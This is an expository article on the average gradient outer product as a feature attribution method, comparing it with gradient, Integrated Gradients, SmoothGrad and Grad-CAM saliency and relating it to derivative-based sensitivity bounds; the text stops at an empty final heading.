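# The average gradient outer product (AGOP) as a feature attribution method for neural networks

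## Explaining a prediction by its gradient

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix that records how strongly a model's output responds to small changes in its inputs, averaged over a dataset. It came from statistics and was first applied to neural networks in a theory of how they learn which parts of their input to use. More recently, researchers have used it for feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it matters to the model's output. A feature can be an applicant's income in a lending model or one pixel of a photograph. Attributions for an image usually form a saliency map, a heatmap with one score per pixel.

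People want such scores because a network computes its prediction from a very large number of learned weights that nobody can interpret directly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A good saliency map would give the snow high scores, so a developer could see that the classifier's correct answers relied on the wrong evidence. Regulators and users also ask for an explanation of each prediction in fields such as credit scoring, medical risk and fraud detection, according to *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026).

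All the attribution methods below are post-hoc, meaning they study how a trained model's output depends on its input. The alternative, which Wang and colleagues call ante-hoc explanation, is to build a model that people can understand unaided, such as a small decision tree.

Attributions can be local or global. A local attribution explains one prediction, such as the refusal of one loan application. A global attribution is a single set of scores over a whole dataset that shows which features the model relies on in general. The two can disagree without either being wrong, because a feature that decides a few cases may hardly matter in the rest.

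### The input gradient

Suppose a model takes two features and outputs the score $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - 3x_2$. At the input (2, 1) the score is 1. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.01 lifts the score to about 1.04, a change four times as large as the change in the feature. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.01 lowers the score to 0.97, a change three times as large and in the opposite direction. These two rates, 4 and −3, are the partial derivatives of the score, and together they form the input gradient, $g = (4, -3)$. In general the partial derivative for feature $j$ is

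$$g_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x + \epsilon e_j) - f(x)}{\epsilon},$$

where $e_j$ is a step of length one along feature $j$ alone.

The gradient depends on the input. At (0.5, 1) the same model has the gradient (1, −3), so the output is now more sensitive to $x_2$ than to $x_1$. A real network has no such short formula, but backpropagation can compute the partial derivatives for every input feature in one backward pass. Training already uses backpropagation to adjust the weights.

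A classifier has one output per class, and we can differentiate either the class's logit or its probability. The logit is the raw score the network gives the class, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods commonly use the logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generates images that maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, since the probability can go up merely because the scores of the other classes go down. Below, $f_c$ is the logit of class $c$.

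The same paper introduced the simplest gradient attribution for image networks, the absolute gradient, which later authors often call the vanilla gradient:

$$a_j = \left| \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_j} \right|.$$

Linear models motivate this approach. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel affects the score. For a network, the gradient gives the weights of the linear function that best approximates the network near the given input. In the two-feature example, the scores at (2, 1) are 4 and 3. Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether their saliency maps could locate objects. They used the maps as input to a segmentation procedure and entered the results in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning entry had an error of 29.9%, but it used full supervision, whereas the saliency maps came from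 a network trained only on image labels.

Sensitivity is not the same thing as contribution, however. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Propagation-based explanations*, a University of Washington lecture, remark that the gradient measures the effect of a small change and need not match the effect of removing a feature. Gradient times input is an attempt to get closer to removal:

$$a_j = x_j \cdot \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_j}.$$

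Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box* that this product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact. In the example it gives 8 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the score by 3, but setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by only 4, half the estimate, because the slope flattens as $x_1$ approaches zero. In images, the multiplication also means that if black has the value zero, a black ball on a white background can never receive any attribution, however much the classifier depends on it.

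Turning local gradients into a global score requires combining the results for many inputs. A plain average can hide a feature's influence: if the derivative is +2 on half the inputs and −2 on the other half, the feature scores zero, although the output depends on it everywhere. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on attribution between the layers of a network, reports that earlier attempts at a dataset-wide score ran into cancellation between positive and negative attributions. The AI safety organisation settled on the root mean square, the square root of the average squared score. AGOP averages products of derivatives, and the products on its diagonal are likewise squares.

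### Saturation

The gradient can be zero for a feature that the output depends on, a problem called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-input example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, so both the absolute gradient and gradient times input assign the feature zero attribution, even though it is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

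Gradients can also miss important information in practical neural networks. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that an inactive ReLU has zero gradient but can still carry information. They also note that the sigmoid and tanh functions, which serve as gates in some networks for sequences, are nearly flat at high and low inputs, even though those inputs may be very significant.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient over the whole way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

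$$a_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j} \, d\alpha.$$

In the saturated example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, the entire change in the output. In the two-feature example with baseline (0, 0), the scores are 4 and −3, which add up to 1, the difference between the output at (2, 1) and the output at the baseline. The gradient-times-input scores add up to 5. Integrated Gradients scores always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness, apart from the small error of replacing the integral with a sum. The method takes more computation, which Sundararajan and colleagues put at 20 to 300 network calls per input.

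Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. As Wang and colleagues observe, it supplies one equation for as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many attributions satisfy it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that many paths from baseline to input preserve completeness, not just the straight one. The baseline is a more troublesome choice. A feature whose value equals its baseline always scores zero, so the black ball has the same problem as before if the baseline is a black image. Apollo Research considered zero and the dataset mean as baselines and found no principled way to pick one. A commenter on its post doubted that completeness was worth having at all.

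Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, don't need gradients in their general form. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which reveals the features one at a time and assigns each the change it makes to the expected output, averaged over all possible orders. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model, typically linear, to the classifier's behaviour around one input and reads the scores off that model. Even methods whose scores add up to the same total can divide it differently among the features. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while averaging over orders, as Shapley-based methods do, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers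 "somewhat subjective", which seems right, since it depends on what the person asking wants to know.

### Gradient noise

The other fault is that a plot of the absolute gradient for a photograph shows bright pixels scattered over the image, many of them far from the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. They took an image, added noise too faint for a person to notice, and tracked the partial derivatives with respect to a single pixel's red, green and blue values along the line from the clean image to the noisy one. The derivatives changed a great deal, even though the network classified every image along the line correctly.

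If the gradient at one exact point is partly an accident of that point, an average over its surroundings should be more informative. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting gradients:

$$a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well in the paper's trials, and using more than 50 samples brought little visible gain. Smilkov and colleagues compared the maps by eye, since they had no record of which pixels the network used. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the maps consistently more coherent than those of Integrated Gradients or the plain gradient. They also allowed that the speckle might accurately reflect the network's behavior, in which case smoothing would remove true information.

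Grad-CAM addresses a different complaint, that pixel-level gradient maps of one image look nearly the same whichever class they are supposed to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer of an image network. The output of such a layer is a stack of small grids, the feature maps, each of which marks where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map $F_k$ to get a weight $w_k$ for it, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps only the positive part:

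$$w_k = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{u=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial F_k(u)}, \qquad s(u) = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_k w_k F_k(u)\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of cells in the grid, $F_k(u)$ is the value of the feature map in cell $u$, and $s(u)$ is that cell's score. On ImageNet, boxes drawn from these maps located the main object with a top-1 error of 56.51%, against 61.12% for boxes from the pixel gradient of the same network. The gain comes with a loss of detail. For the networks in the paper the map has only 14 by 14 cells, which the user then has to stretch over the full image.

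SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a single image, and Grad-CAM averages them over positions in the image. Neither uses the model's gradients at other inputs in the dataset, whereas AGOP averages the outer products of gradients across the dataset.

### How AGOP became an attribution method

AGOP came to attribution from research on feature learning, the process by which a network learns to pick out useful patterns in its training data. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (December 2022) proposed that networks learn features by amplifying the inputs to which their output is most sensitive, in the proportions given by the average gradient outer product. They proved this for some restricted forms of training and supported it elsewhere with experiments. A later version appeared in *Science*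 in March 2024, and UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* presented the formula to the public under the abbreviation AGOP. In *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) used it to explain the rigid structure of data representations in a network's last layers. The general proposal remains a conjecture, which Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, describe as supported by experiments but lacking a theoretical basis.

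The step towards attribution came in August 2025, when *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the diagonal of the AGOP matrix to measure feature importance in a model for tabular data. In a model of Californian house prices, for instance, longitude ranked highest, which fits the higher prices near the coast. The paper left a comparison with Shapley values and gradient-based scores to future work.

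Raj Katakam of Credit Karma made comparisons of that kind in two papers in May 2026. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) applies the AGOP's diagonal to image classifiers, both as a fixed map for the whole model and as weights on the gradient for a single image. It compares the results with the absolute gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM. *AGOP-IxG*, which covers tabular data, passes the gradient through a truncated version of the full matrix before multiplying by the input. It compares this method with SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and plain gradient times input.

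## What the AGOP matrix and its diagonal measure

Take a dataset of $n$ inputs with $d$ features each, and let the column $g_i$ hold the model's input gradient at the $i$-th input. Multiplying this column by its own transpose gives the outer product $g_i g_i^\top$, a $d \times d$ table whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the $j$-th partial derivative times the $k$-th. For the gradient (4, −3) of the earlier two-feature model, the outer product is

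$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & -12 \\ -12 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The AGOP matrix is the average of these tables over the dataset:

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top, \qquad M_{jk} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_j} \, \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_k}.$$

On the diagonal $k = j$, so both factors are the same derivative and the entry is its mean square:

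$$M_{jj} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x_j} \right)^2.$$

The square root of a diagonal entry is the root-mean-square derivative, which is easier to interpret because it is in units of output per unit of the feature. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) takes the square root of the whole matrix to return to this scale. A Sobol index, a better-known sensitivity measure, is a share of the output's variance.

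### A four-feature example

Consider the model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 x_3$ with a fourth feature, $x_4$, that it ignores. Let the four features be independent standard normal variables, so each has mean 0 and variance 1. The gradient is $g = (2, x_3, x_2, 0)$ and its outer product is

$$g g^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2x_3 & 2x_2 & 0 \\ 2x_3 & x_3^2 & x_2 x_3 & 0 \\ 2x_2 & x_2 x_3 & x_2^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

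The averages of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_2 x_3$ over many inputs are 0, and the averages of $x_2^2$ and $x_3^2$ are 1. Every off-diagonal entry of $M$ is therefore 0, and the diagonal is (4, 1, 1, 0). A real dataset gives only approximately these values. With 10,000 inputs, the entry for $x_2$ and $x_3$ would typically differ from 0 by about 0.01.

The mean gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0), which would rank $x_2$ and $x_3$ equal to the ignored feature because their positive and negative slopes cancel. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) shows that a diagonal entry of the AGOP can be zero only if the derivative is zero at every input in the dataset, and that the feature's whole row and column are then zero too.

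Squaring also discards information. A mean square is always the squared mean plus the variance, so

$$M_{jj} = \bar{g}_j^2 + \text{Var}(g_j),$$

where $\bar{g}_j$ is the mean derivative. The 4 for $x_1$ comes entirely from the mean, because the slope is 2 everywhere. The 1 for $x_2$ is all variance. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the diagonal, but anyone who stores the mean gradient next to it can. The same split holds for the whole matrix, which is the covariance matrix of the gradients plus $\bar{g}\bar{g}^\top$. Radhakrishnan and colleagues accordingly note that the AGOP can be viewed as a covariance matrix when the gradients are centred.

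### Directions and off-diagonal entries

The full matrix also covers changes to several features at once. Let $z$ be a direction of length one in the input space. The slope of the output along $z$ is $g^\top z$, and its mean square is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i^\top z)^2 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z^\top g_i g_i^\top z = z^\top M z.$$

So $z^\top M z$ is the mean squared rate of change of the output along a unit vector $z$. In the example, raising $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally, with $z = (1, 1, 0, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(4 + 1)/2 = 2.5$. Like any derivative, this rate describes small steps. Along $(0, 1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ the formula gives 1, but a step of length 1 changes the output by $(x_2 + x_3)/\sqrt{2} + 1/2$, which has a mean square of 1.25, because the product term is nonlinear.

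Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) point out in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the direction that matters most is the top eigenvector of $M$, the one with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it, and equals $z^\top M z$ when $z$ is that direction. In the four-feature example, the eigenvectors are the feature axes, and the top one is the $x_1$ axis, with eigenvalue 4.

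Tansley and colleagues also work out a matrix with non-zero off-diagonal entries. Their function is $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, with inputs equally likely to fall in any of the four quadrants. Each derivative is 1 when its feature is positive and 0 otherwise. Each is therefore 1 half of the time, and both are 1 together a quarter of the time:

$$M = \frac{1}{4} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

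The top eigenvector is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 3/4. Raising both features together therefore moves the output more than raising one and lowering the other, which corresponds to the eigenvalue 1/4. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the two features tend to move the output in the same direction and negative if they tend to move it in opposite directions. Pasternak describes such an entry as the similarity between the gradients of two features, much like a covariance.

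The off-diagonal entries do not reliably show interactions, meaning cases where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Katakam says these entries "may capture non-linear interactions" and lists discarding them as a limitation of the diagonal methods for images. But the function in Tansley and colleagues' example is a sum of two separate terms, with no interaction, and its off-diagonal entries are 1/4. In the four-feature model, $x_2$ and $x_3$ act only through their product, yet their entry is zero. The model $2x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_3^2/2$, where each feature acts alone, has exactly the same matrix $M$ on the same data, so neither the diagonal nor the full matrix can show that $x_2$ and $x_3$ act jointly. The mixed second derivative $\partial^2 f / \partial x_2 \partial x_3$ can show this, because it is 1 for the product and 0 for any sum of one-feature terms.

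### Choosing the output

The El Niño networks of Hui and colleagues predict a single temperature index, so they have only one output to differentiate. For image and tabular classifiers, Katakam differentiates the logit of the class the model predicts for each input. The matrix then combines gradients of different functions, one for each predicted class.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues define the matrix for several outputs through the Jacobian $J$, which stacks the gradients of all outputs as rows. They average $J^\top J$, which Tansley and colleagues write out as a sum over classes:

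$$J^\top J = \sum_{c} \nabla f_c \, \nabla f_c^\top.$$

This version doesn't need a predicted class, but it weights every class equally. A feature that only separates two very unlikely classes adds as much to the total as one that separates the two most likely classes.

A third possibility is the probability $p_c$ of the predicted class. Its gradient is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c (1 - p_c) \Big( \nabla f_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla f_k \Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{p_k}{1 - p_c}.$$

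The bracket compares the predicted class with its rivals, weighting each rival by its probability. The factor in front shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. This hardly matters for a single saliency map, because the factor scales all features alike. In an average over inputs, however, the factor acts as a weight, and the outer product squares it. The networks in Katakam's synthetic tabular tests had an average confidence of about 0.99 on the test cases they classified correctly. An input at that confidence counts about 1/640 as much as one with the same bracket and a probability of 0.5. A probability-based $M$ therefore mostly describes the inputs on which the model is undecided. That could be useful for studying close decisions, but it summarises the model's behaviour on typical inputs poorly.

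### Choosing the data and the units

An AGOP attribution describes a model on a particular population, so it can change even when the model does not. If the four-feature model is applied to a population in which $x_3$ has mean 3 instead of 0, the entry for $x_2$, which is the mean of $x_3^2$, rises from 1 to 10 and overtakes the entry for $x_1$. If instead $x_2$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of 0.5, their off-diagonal entry becomes 0.5. The original definition uses the training data. Hui and colleagues allow any reference set the user provides, though their experiments also used all the training inputs. To understand how a deployed model treats its current users, it makes more sense to compute $M$ on recent inputs, which need no labels.

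Labels are needed only for a further option in Katakam's image method, which skips every input that the model misclassifies. This is meant to keep errors from early training out of the statistics when the matrix is accumulated during training, and the paper acknowledges that it departs from the original formulation. The case for skipping is weaker for a finished model, because misclassified inputs are often the ones an auditor cares about, and the model's predictions on them may depend on different features.

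Units have an even larger effect. Suppose $x_1$ is a length and we convert it from metres to centimetres. Its values become 100 times larger, so the same model now has a slope of 0.02 instead of 2. The diagonal entry falls by a factor of 10,000, from 4 to 0.0004. The feature drops from first place to third, just ahead of the one the model ignores, even though every prediction is unchanged. Its off-diagonal entries shrink by a factor of 100, which also changes the eigenvectors.

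The usual solution is to standardise each feature by dividing it by its standard deviation, so that a unit step means one standard deviation. Hui and colleagues did this for all 2,162 of their inputs, and Katakam did it for the synthetic tables. Standardising makes a length comparable with an income, but it is still a choice of units. A yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for 1% of people has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so standardising it cuts its diagonal entry to about a hundredth of what it would be if the feature were coded as 0 or 1. Whether a rare feature should score lower for being rare depends on what the attribution is for. Scaling is less of a problem for pixels, because they usually share one scale and multiplying all features by the same number doesn't change their ranking.

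Adding a constant to a feature does not change the AGOP if the network compensates for the shift, because the AGOP uses only gradients. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks for handwritten digits that computed the same function, one with pixels from 0 to 1 and the other with pixels from −1 to 0. The two networks had identical plain gradient maps, but their gradient times input maps differed.

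### The logit-shift problem

Using logits for attribution has a more basic difficulty. The softmax computes each probability as

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}.$$

If we add the same function $h(x)$ to every logit, the factor $e^{h(x)}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax, so the probabilities, predictions and training loss stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla h$, which can be any vector at a given input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own" and advised practitioners to avoid them.

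AGOP has the same problem. Suppose the four-feature model is made into a two-class classifier with logits $f$ and $-f$. The gradient of the predicted logit is $g$ or $-g$, and both give the same outer product, so $\text{diag}(M)$ is still (4, 1, 1, 0). If $5x_4$ is added to both logits, the probabilities still don't depend on $x_4$, but the diagonal becomes (4, 1, 1, 25) and $x_4$ ranks first. Off-diagonal entries can also change while the probabilities stay the same. Adding $f$ to both original logits gives $2f$ and 0, and changes the entry for $x_2$ and $x_3$ from 0 to about 0.63. Subtracting $f$ from both instead changes it to about −0.63.

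Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made such a change to VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps based on logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether they were meant to locate a soccer ball or a maze. Maps based on probabilities did not change. Lerma and Lucas also showed that the loss has zero derivative with respect to the added term, so further training would not correct it. They warned that someone could tamper with a public model this way without anyone noticing from its outputs.

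These cases prove that a logit gradient can mislead, but they don't show how often it does in unaltered networks. Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why the gradients of ordinary networks look so sensible. They hypothesized that a logit implicitly models which images are typical of its class. To test this, they trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a penalty that either pulled this implicit model towards the real data or pushed it away. When they deleted the pixels that the gradients ranked as least relevant, networks trained with the pull kept their accuracy best and those trained with the push did worst, which supports the hypothesis. The pull reduced accuracy to 72.2%, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network. If the hypothesis is right, an AGOP matrix built from logits partly measures what makes an input typical of its class, which may differ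 from what separates that class from others.

### Remedies

Centring removes the ambiguity. Before differentiating, subtract the average of all $C$ logits:

$$\tilde{f}_c = f_c - \frac{1}{C} \sum_{k=1}^{C} f_k.$$

Subtracting the average logit from each logit removes any function added to all of them, because the average contains that function too. In the example, the average logit is $5x_4$, so centring restores the logits to $f$ and $-f$ and the diagonal to (4, 1, 1, 0).

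Another remedy is to use the log-odds of the predicted class, $\log \frac{p_c}{1 - p_c}$. Its gradient is exactly the bracket in the formula for $\nabla p_c$ above. It compares the class with its likeliest rivals, and it lacks the factor that makes inputs with confident predictions count for so little. The example shows how the options behave:

| Output differentiated | diag(M) with logits $f$ and $-f$ | diag(M) after adding $5x_4$ to both |
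|---|---|---|
| Predicted logit | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 1, 25) |
| All logits | (8, 2, 2, 0) | (8, 2, 2, 50) |
| Centred predicted logit | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 1, 0) |
| Log-odds of the predicted class | (16, 4, 4, 0) | (16, 4, 4, 0) |

The same comparison with other classes appears in research on saliency maps. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, observed that features important for one class may also be important for others, and proposed subtracting the other classes' maps in proportion to their probabilities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM. Before the final ReLU, the map based on a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the class's logit map and those of the other classes, so any function shared by the logits cancels.

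Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared several such contrasts on nine pretrained ImageNet classifiers by nudging each image's pixels in the direction of the gradient. With the probability-weighted contrast, or a contrast against only the strongest other class, the nudges raised the class's probability and the accuracy. With the raw logit, or a contrast against the mean of the other logits, they mainly raised the logit. The contrast with the mean is the centred logit up to a constant factor, but the formula printed in the review subtracts the sum of the other gradients instead of their mean. With more than two classes, that formula would not cancel a shift common to all logits.

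So centring guards against a shift but otherwise behaves much like the raw logit, at least in networks with many classes. This suggests that the shared part of the logit gradients is small in ordinary networks with many classes. It may not be small in a network with two classes, such as the one Katakam used for photorealistic scenes. Computing $M$ with both raw and centred logits would show whether it is small in a particular model. The log-odds seem the better choice for explaining why the model preferred one class to the others.

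Some evidence favours keeping logits. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally prefer probabilities but make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients. Their maps from the log-probability mostly looked the same as those from the probability. For AGOP, the log-probability would not solve the weighting problem, because its gradient carries the factor $1 - p_c$. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods localised more strongly with logits than with probabilities, and says that attribution research often fails to distinguish clearly between the two.

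Gradients are not fully reliable for any choice of output. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency ripple to the loss, which barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. Similarly, adding $0.01 \sin(1000 x_4)$ to the four-feature model changes the output by at most 0.01, but the derivative along $x_4$ now swings between −10 and 10, and its mean square is 50. The ripple would cancel in the mean gradient, but it puts $x_4$ far ahead of every other feature in $\text{diag}(M)$. Averaging over a dataset therefore does not by itself prevent noisy gradients from distorting AGOP.

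### Memory and computing time

The diagonal takes little memory because it has one number per feature. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and Katakam puts the size of the diagonal at about 600 kilobytes. The full matrix for the same images has about 22.7 billion entries and would take about 90 gigabytes at four bytes each, or about half that if we store each symmetric pair of entries once. For the 96 by 96 pixel face images that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, the full matrix is 27,648 by 27,648 and takes about 3 gigabytes. For a table with 20 columns, the full matrix has only 400 entries.

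Both forms need the same gradients. With the predicted logit, each input requires one forward and one backward pass. Software can process a whole batch at once. Katakam's code for tabular data, for example, sums each input's largest logit and differentiates the sum once. Since each logit depends only on its own input, the result contains a separate gradient for every input. This fails if the network mixes information between inputs in a batch, as batch normalisation does during training. The all-outputs version needs one backward pass per class, or 1,000 per image for an ImageNet classifier.

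After each backward pass, computing the diagonal takes $d$ multiplications and computing the full matrix takes about $d^2$. Finding the eigenvectors takes additional operations, whose number grows roughly with $d^3$. Hui and colleagues built the full matrix for their 2,162 features from 10,000 simulated years of climate data, with three time points a month, and computed its eigenvectors. This took about 188 seconds on four processor cores, and each explanation after that took about 0.005 seconds.

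Larger inputs don't require forming the full matrix $M$. If $G$ is the matrix whose rows are the $n$ gradients, then $M = G^\top G / n$ has at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues. For 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels, $G$ takes about 600 megabytes, while $M$ would take 90 gigabytes. The leading eigenvectors of $M$ can be computed from the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix $G G^\top$. For bigger datasets, Hui and colleagues recommend approximations that keep only the strongest directions. These either compress the gradients in one pass over the data or use a randomised method that makes several passes. Katakam also stores only the leading eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, and applies them to a gradient with two small multiplications.

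## What a large or small diagonal entry says about importance

Engineers who run large computer simulations used the diagonal entries of the AGOP matrix before the matrix had that name. They call the mean squared derivative a derivative-based global sensitivity measure and use it to find inputs they can safely ignore. Researchers in their field, global sensitivity analysis, have worked out what can be guaranteed from this measure and when it is misleading. Most of their results also apply to neural networks, because the proofs require only a function with a gradient.

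*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) traces the idea to the Morris method, a test for simulations with many inputs that takes little compute. Morris changed one input at a time by a fairly large step and averaged the resulting slopes over random starting points. Positive and negative slopes could cancel, so Campolongo and colleagues averaged absolute values instead. Sobol’ and Gershman had meanwhile proposed averaging exact derivatives, in 1995 according to *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues, 2023). Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009) proved the main theorem about the squared version in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*.

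### A ceiling on a feature's effect

The theorem relates the diagonal entry to the total Sobol index, which measures how much of the output's variance involves a given feature. Assume that the features are independent. Take an input $x$, redraw feature $j$ from its own distribution, leave the other features alone, and call the result $x'$. Then

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f(x'))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

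The factor of one half is needed because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. The numerator is therefore the variance that feature $j$ causes when the other features are held fixed, averaged over their values.

In the four-feature model $2x_1 + x_2 x_3$, the output has variance 5, of which 4 comes from the first term and 1 from the second. Redrawing $x_1$ accounts for all of the first term's variance, so its index is 4/5 = 0.8. Redrawing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ accounts for all of the product's variance, so each has an index of 1/5 = 0.2. The unused $x_4$ has an index of 0. The indices add up to 1.2 because the product's variance is counted for both $x_2$ and $x_3$.

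A Poincaré inequality connects these indices to derivatives. It formalises the idea that a function with small slopes can't vary much. For any function $h$ of feature $j$ alone,

$$\text{Var}(h) \le C_j \, \mathbb{E}\big[h'(x_j)^2\big],$$

where the Poincaré constant $C_j$ depends only on how the feature is distributed. For a normal feature it is the variance. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 it is $1/\pi^2$, or about 0.101.

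Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, derive the bound by holding the other features fixed, which leaves a function of $x_j$ alone, and applying the inequality to it. Averaging over the other features then turns the left side into the numerator of the Sobol index and the right side into $C_j M_{jj}$. Dividing by the output variance gives

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{C_j \, M_{jj}}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

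This argument needs the features to be independent, so that fixing the others does not change the distribution of $x_j$. Sobol’ and Kucherenko proved the bound for uniform and normal features, and *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended it to a broader class of distributions.

In the four-feature model, every constant is 1 and the diagonal is (4, 1, 1, 0), so the bounds are 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. They equal the true indices because the output is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed. The bound can also be close for functions that are nonlinear in individual features. Sobol’ and Kucherenko tested a function of 15 normally distributed features with linear, sine, cosine and quadratic terms, and the bound exceeded the true index by 0% to 26%.

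The bound also doesn't depend on a feature's units. Converting a length from metres to centimetres divides its diagonal entry by 10,000 but multiplies its Poincaré constant by the same factor, so the product $C_j M_{jj}$ stays the same. This makes the product a better basis for comparing features than $M_{jj}$ alone. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss suggest treating a feature as unimportant if the bound is below a threshold such as 5% of the variance.

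Derivatives are useful here because they take little computation, even with many features. Estimating the Sobol indices directly takes, for each input, one evaluation of the model plus one for each redrawn feature. For 1,000 rows of a 20-column table that is 21,000 evaluations, which a neural network can do almost instantly, so there is little reason to use a derivative-based bound instead. For 1,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 150 million. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, backpropagation takes no more computation than four to six evaluations per input, however many features there are.

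### Why a large entry proves little

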